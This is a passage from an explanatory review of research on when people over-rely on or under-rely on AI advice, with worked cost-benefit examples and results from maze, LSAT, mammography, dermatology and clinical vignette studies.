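| A check takes 20 minutes | 0.7 | 60 | 20 | 48% |
| The user would spot few errors | 0.1 | 60 | 2 | 33% |
| An error would cost ten hours | 0.7 | 600 | 2 | 0.5% |

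In the third row, a user who would miss nine errors in ten gains little by checking, even when the assistant is often wrong. Novices who miss this many errors therefore have little reason to check more.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a fuller version of this rule, in which a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. If redoing the formula takes 15 minutes, finding the error saves 45 minutes instead of 60, and the break-even point rises to 6.3%. Workers in their model can also choose how thoroughly to check, and each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last.

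### Mazes with a faulty guide

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In five studies, 731 online participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

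The researchers varied the costs and rewards in several ways:

- **Difficulty of the task.** The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Without a route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. Drawing the route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest, where solving the maze unaided took the most work.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right...") that they had to match to the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route drawn, and apparently about as many as people who got no explanation.
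- **Reward.** People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned $0.50 than when it earned $0.01.
- **Value of the explanation.** In the last study, participants could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for a drawn route on a medium maze than on a small one, and more for a drawn route than for written directions.

In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. But someone who never decided to check may still notice a blue line running through a wall. Drawn routes reduce the effort of checking, but they also make errors easier to notice, so they are weak evidence that people choose how much effort to put into checking. The effect of pay is better evidence, because a larger bonus does not make an error more visible.

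The choice of task also favoured the theory in some respects. The team had abandoned two earlier preregistered studies, which used questions about Wikipedia passages, after seeing no large effect. They think the passages were too easy to skim. They may be right, but they found support for the theory only after moving to a task that suited it. People can also tell for certain from a drawn route whether the exit is correct, whereas few explanations of a diagnosis or a legal argument could show for certain that it is right.

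### Why explanations often fail to help

Before the maze studies, most evidence suggested that explanations made people accept advice more readily whether it was right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The study used an AI whose accuracy matched people's, so that each could correct the other. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

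Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. The researchers classified a sample of participants' own accounts of what they did, and only about 5% mentioned using an explanation to validate the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT questions, 2% did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the LSAT explanations took a lot of effort to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies generally, arguing that people have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much work as doing the task.

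Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a language model in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Wrong answers did better from the start because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

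Links to sources shown without an explanation had a different effect, raising agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. Participants clicked a link only about a quarter of the time, but a link lets those who want to check do so without searching. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A reader could find one such contradiction in a few seconds. The explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people were Brazilian, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half.

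Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that explanations can help people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They gave people LSAT questions or visual puzzles with a panel missing from a pattern. The AI was right on 60% of the items, and each group had 20 people.

| | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
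|---|---|---|
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT, with the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Visual puzzles, with the model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, with the AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |

On the LSAT, people who saw explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI's 60%. On the visual puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected the smallest share of errors, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The contrast may arise because a reader can compare a verbal argument with the wording of an LSAT question, but has to translate a verbal account of a picture back into shapes, much as the maze participants had to translate written directions. However, the LSAT explanations came from a newer model, so they may just have been better.

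How much the reader already knows may also matter. In the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against an answer seemed to help participants most if they thought they could solve the problem given time. These participants judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they saw both sides, and 47.4% when they saw the answer alone. Those who already knew the solution did best with no explanation. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, since someone who already knows the solution can easily check an answer without an explanation.

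### The case for deferring

If an assistant is wrong on 2% of spreadsheet formulas, checking 100 of them takes 200 minutes and saves 84 minutes. A user who accepts all 100 will accept two wrong ones on average. A researcher would count each as over-reliance, but a user who can't tell which formulas are wrong has no better policy. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related view in psychology, that people with limited time and mental capacity may rely on a model when a task demands more than they can process.

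Rejecting an AI's answers can be a bigger mistake than accepting them unchecked. Cohen and colleagues told 27 people that an AI had been right on about 76% of visual puzzles in the past. Participants scored 37.0% alone and only 49.8% after seeing its answers. If the AI had remained as accurate as before, they would have scored far higher by copying every answer.

Raees and Papangelis would not call such copying appropriate reliance, because the user is complying without being able to tell good advice from bad. They are right that the user lacks this ability, but copying may still be reasonable, since learning to tell the difference may take more effort than avoiding the errors is worth.

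The case becomes stronger as models improve, because fewer answers are worth checking. Yet a better model can also let more errors through. With the numbers from the spreadsheet example:

- When the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves 2.1 minutes and costs 2, so the user checks. The check misses 30% of errors, and 1.5% of the final answers are wrong.
- When the assistant improves and is wrong 4% of the time, a check saves only 1.68 minutes, so the user stops checking. Now 4% of the final answers are wrong.

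The user is still better off, losing 2.4 minutes per answer instead of 2.9, but anyone else who depends on the work gets more than twice as many errors. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, small differences in ability can determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all, and more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at finding errors.

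They stress that this happens without any bias or miscalculation, because the worker and the employer have different losses. If a wrong formula loses the worker one hour and the employer ten, a check at a 2% error rate is worth 0.84 minutes to the worker and 8.4 to the employer. Skipping the check is therefore sensible for the worker, even though the employer has good reason to want it done.

Huang and colleagues showed how real data could fit the model by using the records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case but matched the experts' full diagnosis in 39.5% of cases instead of 44.7%. The difference is two cases, far too few to draw conclusions about clinicians, but losing some accuracy to save time is the kind of trade-off the model describes.

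### What a user may get wrong

The argument for deferring depends on users knowing roughly how often the assistant is wrong. Someone who believes the error rate is 2% when it is 10% will skip checks that would save 4.2 minutes each. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate language models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. But experiments can exaggerate the problem. Marcoccia and her colleagues gave participants advice that was nearly always wrong, and the participants had no way of knowing this.

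Stephen Aarons, the lawyer whose brief contained invented testimony, said he had not understood how much AI could make up. Suppose that checking the summary would have taken an hour and caught 90% of serious errors, and that being held in contempt set him back the equivalent of 100 hours. Checking would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a serious error was above 1.1%. On these assumptions, even a purely self-interested lawyer should have checked, unless he thought the tool was extremely reliable.

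An average error rate can also mislead, because errors cluster. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions and 21% of unusual ones, and one question in twenty is unusual. The user should check only the unusual questions, because a check saves 8.8 minutes on those and 0.4 on ordinary ones. Yet the overall error rate is 2%, which seems to justify never checking. People may even check unusual questions less than ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even when it was less accurate on them.

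The time lost to an error also varies. Suppose 99 errors in 100 waste ten minutes each and the other wastes 5,010. The average is still 60 minutes, but a user who has met 30 errors has about a 74% chance of never having seen the serious kind. A user who hasn't seen it will think an error wastes ten minutes and will conclude that a two-minute check isn't worth it, even if the assistant is wrong one time in five. A programmer who has seen only harmless bugs in AI-written code is in this position until the first security hole.

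People who skip checks also miss the evidence that would correct these mistakes, because they may find no errors however many there are. The rule counts only what a check saves on the current answer, but a check also provides information about later answers. Suppose a user who believes that errors are rare checks ten answers anyway, which takes 20 minutes. If the true error rate is 20%, there is a 78% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.86¹⁰), and a user who then starts checking saves an average of 6.4 minutes on every later answer. A few checks can therefore be worthwhile even when none is justified under the rule.

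In the simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), people also took cues from how others used the AI. When the AI was inaccurate and the tasks were hard, making checks easier did not reduce the harm, because people still copied those who skipped them. Making checks visible to others did reduce it. These results depend on how strongly the simulated people copy each other, which would have to be measured in real workplaces.

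### Whether people defer at the right times

If people judged well when to defer, a person with an AI should do better than either alone, because each could make up for the other's errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

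| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Results were worse when people chose between fixed options than when they created something, such as a text or an image.

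Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. If the errors of people and the AI were independent, someone who chose the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 95%, so these participants chose well. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, barely better than chance, while the AI scored 73% and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

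Each hotel review was either genuine or fake, so a team that scored below the AI must have overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. These participants would have scored higher by accepting the AI's answer every time. People often accept wrong advice and reject right advice in the same task because they cannot tell the two apart, so over-reliance alone does not explain the average loss in such experiments.

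*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the 2024 analysis, finds a similar pattern. Across 1,955 measured effects, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, so the shortfall has persisted through a large change in the technology. It looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap.

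Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers design experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Teams did somewhat better in the studies that gave such feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Without feedback, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong, and many users outside the laboratory don't get feedback either.

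### A calculation that nobody carries out

Hardly anyone multiplies *p*, *d* and *L* before accepting an answer. The calculation takes effort, and deciding whether that effort is worthwhile would require another calculation, so at some point the decision has to rest on a quick impression. Vasconcelos and colleagues call over-reliance a strategic choice, but in the economic framework they borrow, people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously. This is compatible with the default-interventionist model. System 1 supplies a sense of how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much an error would matter and how tedious a check would be, and System 2 steps in only if that impression favours checking.

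On this view, people should respond to pay and difficulty, as they did in the mazes, but make mistakes when their impressions are wrong. For example, they may judge how likely an answer is to be correct by how right it feels. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's displayed reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. Participants' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were right. When they did not, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were right.

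Shaw and Nave's paid participants also seem to have skipped checks that were worth making. The assistant was wrong about half the time and at least $0.20 depended on each answer, so a check that caught 70% of errors was worth at least 0.5 × 0.7 × $0.20 = 7 cents, which is what 21 seconds of work pays at $12 an hour. Adding up the prices in a bat-and-ball problem takes less time than that, yet they followed most of the faulty advice they asked for. Some may not have known how to check, and following the advice could have been reasonable for them, but most of the group could solve such a problem without AI.

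## Conditions that raise or lower over-reliance

Much of the best evidence on what raises or lowers over-reliance comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in cases whose correct diagnosis they know. Doctors have more reason to check an answer than Shaw and Nave's participants did, because they have the training to judge it and a patient may suffer if it is wrong. They still follow wrong advice, but how often varies greatly between studies.

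### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The system was a simulation that suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

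| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right, but it helped a good deal when they were wrong. Even then, the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. A hospital that assessed its staff only on cases where the AI was right might not be able to tell its novices from its experts.

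The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no readings without AI for comparison. If these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. The AI's error rate of 12 in 40 was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), and no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

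Sánchez also describes a study that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye-tracking showed the readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. This is the other form of automation bias, in which people miss what the aid misses. The eye movements suggest that the AI made the readers search less thoroughly, in addition to affecting their final answers.

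Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

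Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors didn't lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without AI, so this figure combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of right advice. We also can't tell from the trial whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

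### Why one group of dermatologists relied so little on AI

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study of 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, recruited through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After accepting or rejecting each one, participants learned whether it had been correct and won or lost ten points. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and did not accept about 16% of the correct ones. Their decisions were right 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

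*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". After rating each image, they saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the images.

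The dermatologists rarely followed the AI when it disagreed with them. They deferred to it in only 82 of the 569 cases where they were right and it was wrong, an over-reliance rate of 14%. But they corrected themselves in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and it was right, so their under-reliance rate was 90%. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although copying the AI every time would have raised it to 79%.

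The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. Choudhury's team did not ask for a first answer, so their 50% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Counted in a similar way, the dermatologists ended with a wrong answer in 625 of the 1,115 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 56%. Most of these answers had been wrong before the advice appeared. (The researchers also counted a slider left near the middle as wrong.)

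But different counting does not explain why the dermatologists ignored so much good advice. They were specialists who had already committed to an answer, so they probably had stronger answers of their own to weigh against the AI's than nurses reading a case for the first time. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of 50 general practitioners (GPs), supports this explanation. Only about 10% of the GPs disagreed with wrong AI diagnoses of skin lesions, and those who knew more dermatology did better.

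*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, found that only 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer. *Medical Economics* reports that the tendency to override algorithms, even ones known to be more accurate, is strongest among highly trained experts.

Neither explanation is enough, because dermatologists in an earlier experiment changed their answers more often. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* reports that they also judged images of skin lesions without the AI first, but switched in 46% of the cases in which they were wrong and the AI was right, compared with 10% for Küper's participants.

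The response format may explain some of the remaining difference. Küper's dermatologists were unpaid volunteers, and their easiest option was to leave the slider where it was. In the vignette study, the AI's recommendation was the only answer on the screen. If people tend to keep whatever is already in place, that would produce low reliance in Küper's study and high reliance in the vignette study. This fits the default-interventionist model well, but nobody has compared the two formats with the same doctors and the same cases.

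### Which conditions researchers can test

Comparing whole studies like this is a poor way to find causes because the studies differ in many respects at once. It is better to randomly assign people to conditions that differ in only one respect, such as the time limit or the difficulty of the task, and see whether over-reliance changes. Researchers cannot randomly assign twenty years of experience to a radiologist, so evidence about expertise, trust and personality is mostly correlational, even when it comes from an experiment. Dratsch's experiment shows that wrong suggestions caused errors, but it does not show that experience caused some radiologists to resist them.

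| Condition | Predicted effect on over-reliance | What studies have found | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Increase | More weight on advice in some studies, but no clear rise in wrong decisions | Experiments |
| Workload and interruptions | Increase | No effect of interruptions; little direct evidence on AI assistants | Experiment |
| Task difficulty | Could go either way | People seek and follow more help on hard tasks | Experiments |
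| Answers that are hard to check | Increase | Increase in mazes; indirect support in medicine | Experiments and comparisons between studies |
| Rare errors | Increase | Little direct evidence at realistic error rates | Mostly reviews |
| Subject expertise | Decrease | Usually a decrease, sometimes with more rejection of good advice | Correlation |
| Trust in AI | Increase | Increase, often modest | Correlation |
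| Need for cognition | Decrease | No clear effect | Correlation |
| Reasoning ability | Decrease | Decrease on reasoning problems | Correlation |

### Time pressure

Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not clearly increase over-reliance, although a deadline should do so by leaving less time for System 2.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, half of the images had a time limit. Under the time limit, the experts gave more weight to the AI's estimates, as dual-process theory predicts, but still slightly more to their own.

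The time limit did not increase the number of correct judgements that became wrong after wrong advice. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier account of the experiment, reports 38 such cases, about 7% of the 560 judgements made with AI. In these cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the time limit and 19.4 without it.

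So the errors seem to have become larger but no more frequent. The difference in size is based on only 38 cases. Some of these may have nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who judges the same image twice, weeks apart, can easily place it on different sides of a threshold. No group made the second set of estimates without AI, which would have shown how often that happens.

The 7% figure also looks reassuring only because the researchers divided by all judgements, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. On the same measure, Küper's dermatologists would score 1.5% (82 of 5,352) instead of 14%.

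Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and a 2022 study in which time pressure reduced it. In the vignette study, clinicians with 45 seconds for each case accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and those with no limit accepted 49.5%. But the two groups read different cases, so the similar rates are weak evidence about the limit's effect.

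The results are probably mixed because using advice also takes time. The pathologists could read the AI's estimate at a glance, while Shaw and Nave's participants had to type a question and read the reply. A deadline should increase reliance mainly when following the AI is quicker than working alone. These experiments fit that idea, but none varied how long the advice took to use.

### Workload and divided attention

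Dual-process theory also predicts more over-reliance when people do two things at once, because the second task occupies working memory. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review that predates today's assistants, applies this to medicine. It describes clinicians as least likely to catch a system's errors when they are doing several tasks at once, when their shift is ending and when the system has generally been reliable.

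*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the best direct test of whether interruptions and task complexity affect over-reliance. Participants prescribed medicines with the help of computer alerts. They missed prescribing errors when no alert appeared, and they acted on alerts that were wrong. Contrary to what the researchers expected, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often they made these mistakes.

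Interrupting people may be too weak a test of dual-process theory, because they can put a prescription aside and return to it later. Monitoring a patient while reading an AI summary takes up working memory for as long as both tasks last. A fair test would give clinicians a continuous second task and measure whether they accept more wrong advice.

A heavy workload may also make people less likely to take AI advice, since processing the advice takes effort. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people take less algorithmic advice when it requires more mental effort. The paper suggests that users who see themselves as experts find it tiring to keep deciding whether to trust the AI, while less confident users find the task tiring and turn to the AI for relief. If this is right, a heavy workload could increase over-reliance among novices and under-reliance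 among experts, and a study that averaged the two groups might find no effect.

### Difficult tasks and answers that are hard to check

Difficulty could raise or lower over-reliance. Evans and Stanovich list it among the things that trigger System 2, so a hard problem should make people think more. But a hard problem also leaves them without a strong answer of their own, and in De Neys's threshold model, there is then nothing to compete with a confident AI answer and prompt deliberation.

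People rely on help more when a task is hard. In experiments reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants classified shapes with an automated aid. On difficult items, they were more likely to ask for help and were more influenced by it, which could harm their performance when the aid was unreliable.

Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians trusted the AI's recommendations less on cases they considered difficult, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The clinicians also distinguished less sharply between right and wrong recommendations on these cases. Difficulty may therefore make people warier without making them better at finding errors. However, the clinicians rated each case's difficulty on the same screen as the recommendation, so a strange recommendation could have made the case seem harder.

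A difficult task can have an answer that is easy to check. In Vasconcelos's largest mazes, for example, participants over-relied on the AI less when they could see the route. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that users defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

Sánchez thinks differences in how easily doctors can check an AI's output could explain why AI has helped them more in some tasks than in others. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis with GPT-4, a model from 2023, physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. A radiologist needs only a few seconds to inspect a spot the AI has marked, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes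 much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis because the trials differed in many other ways.

The difficulty of checking the AI's output may explain why radiologists could do so badly with AI in the two mammography experiments. A suggested BI-RADS category is an overall verdict, so a radiologist has to reassess the image to check it. A cancer the AI has missed is even harder to catch, because there is no mark to inspect and the radiologist has to search the whole image.

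### Rare errors

People have little reason to doubt an assistant that is nearly always right, so they should be more likely to miss each error it does make. The review of clinical safety makes this claim, and checking such an assistant less is also sensible if checking takes effort. But experiments on AI advice seldom use realistic error rates. The AI was wrong on 21% of Küper's images, 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, and 52% of the cases in the vignette study.

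Experiments use high error rates because, at a rate of 1%, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to meet 12 wrong suggestions. The high rates could make the experiments understate over-reliance, since participants who meet an error every few minutes have more chance to become suspicious than a doctor who meets one a month. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, so they may be less careful than they would be at work, which would make the experiments overstate it.

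In the vignette study, both sets of cases began with four correct recommendations, and the fifth was wrong. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the wrong one, compared with an average of 50% for wrong recommendations. This weakly suggests that a short run of good advice did not make them more willing than usual to accept an error. But four cases are far too few to imitate months of reliable service, and this error may have been easy to spot.

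### Rare diseases and unbalanced training data

Errors also become more likely when the thing that an AI reports is itself rare. Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram and ten of them have cancer. A test that detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women will flag eight of the ten, but it will also flag 99 of the 990 women without cancer. Only

8 / (8 + 99) = 7%

of the flagged women have cancer. People, including doctors, often give a much higher figure because they attend to the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. Someone prone to it will put too much faith in an AI that diagnoses rare diseases.

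Von Felten and colleagues tested how this tendency combines with a biased AI. Their 46 participants decided whether each fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after reading that dengue is very rare in Europe. They used two AI systems, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data that was about 90% dengue. Each system gave advice on 60 cases, which the researchers selected so that half of the advice was right.

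| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 42% | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 45% | 88% |

People followed the unbalanced system far less, whether it was right or wrong. They may have noticed how often it diagnosed dengue and stopped taking it seriously. Yet its advice still affected their answers. Seeing the balanced system's advice lowered participants' odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.79), while seeing the unbalanced system's advice raised those odds by more than half (odds ratio 1.58). As the trials went on, participants also began to choose dengue more often in their first answers, before they had seen the advice for that patient.

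A dual-process theorist could say that people deliberately rejected much of the advice while its repetition made dengue come to mind more easily. But participants may also have sensibly inferred that the patients in this test had dengue more often than Europeans generally do. Even the balanced set contained the three diseases in about equal numbers, which did not match the frequencies participants had read about. Anyone who took the rarity of dengue seriously would have rejected many diagnoses that the researchers scored as right, so some of the apparent under-reliance may just be respect for base rates.

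### Subject expertise

Experts should be harder to mislead because they are more likely to have a strong answer that conflicts with the AI's. They can notice the conflict through System 1 thinking, without slowing down. An experienced radiologist, for example, may see at a glance that a suggestion is wrong.

Most of the evidence agrees. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the effect depended on how experienced the readers were:

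- Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and only 23.3% with it.
- Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%.
- Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

Each figure is based on only 30 readings, but the figures fall in the same order as in the mammography experiment. The very experienced readers resisted the AI better than their counterparts in that experiment, perhaps because a suspected aneurysm has a location that readers could inspect.

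Experts who are less likely to follow wrong advice may also be less likely to follow right advice. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI whether its advice was right or wrong, partly because they trusted it less. The effect through trust was tiny, about a tenth of a percentage point for each year of experience. Dermatologists improved by about one point whether they had more or less than five years of experience.

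In the vignette study, clinicians with more than ten years of experience trusted the AI as much on average as their less experienced colleagues did, but their trust fell more when a recommendation was wrong. The researchers describe this result as exploratory. If it holds up, some experts are better at telling good AI advice from bad, while others simply discount all of it.

Experts also have less to gain from AI. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that AI improved accuracy most for non-specialists, including primary care doctors, and least for dermatologists. The people AI helps most are therefore often the least able to recognise when its advice is wrong, which makes it hard to decide who should have these tools.

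### Trust in AI

Trust should increase over-reliance, because an answer from a trusted source feels right and seems less worth checking. Shaw and Nave's participants followed faulty advice more often if they trusted AI, and the dermatologists who trusted their system more were more likely to accept both its right and its wrong advice. But trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. They also rated their trust after using the system, so some may have reported high trust because they had followed its advice.

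People can also accept advice they do not much trust. In the vignette study, clinicians rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones on the seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have suspected an error and had no better answer. The averages do not show whether the clinicians who doubted the advice were the same ones who accepted it.

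Distrust of machines in particular may matter less than expected. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Because the researchers varied the attribution themselves, the result is better evidence about cause than a questionnaire. The result suggests that much of what looks like over-reliance on AI is the ordinary difficulty of judging advice when one is unsure.

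Confidence in one's own judgement seems to lower reliance on the AI. The pathologists who had been more confident when working alone relied less on the AI two weeks later, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. A user may therefore be confident because they have a strong answer of their own or because the AI has reassured them, and advice about when to check should differ between the two cases.

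### Need for cognition and reasoning ability

There is only weak evidence that people with a high need for cognition examine AI answers more often, although one would expect them to. Among the dermatologists, need for cognition predicted neither trust in the AI nor reliance on it, whether the advice was right or wrong. It also did not clearly help Shaw and Nave's participants reject errors once they had consulted the assistant.

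The prediction may have been too simple. Küper and colleagues had expected need for cognition to increase reliance, because earlier researchers had found that people who score high on it rely more on expert advice and less on their own mental shortcuts. Someone who enjoys thinking may study an AI's answer and be persuaded by it. Doctors may also differ too little in this trait for a six-item questionnaire to detect its effect.

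Reasoning ability is more clearly related to over-reliance. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory study, participants with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow faulty advice. This agrees with dual-process theory, which holds that people need both ability and willingness to replace a wrong default. But the study used reasoning puzzles, and people who are good at puzzles may have rejected the wrong answers because they had already found the right ones. The same ability might not help as much with a question about tax law or a skin lesion if they lack the relevant knowledge.

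## How experience with a tool turns acceptance into a habit

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, but people may use the same assistant every day for months. Experience can make them accept its answers more readily in two ways. They can learn from evidence how reliable the tool is, or they can form a habit, so that a cue such as a finished answer or an "Accept" button prompts them to accept without judging the answer afresh.

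A user may stop checking a tool's answers because they estimate that it is reliable, or because accepting its answers has become a habit. These look the same to an observer, but the difference matters when the tool gets worse. A user who relies on an estimate should start checking again when they learn of the change, while one acting from habit may believe the news and still accept answers without checking.

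### How many correct answers it takes to stop checking

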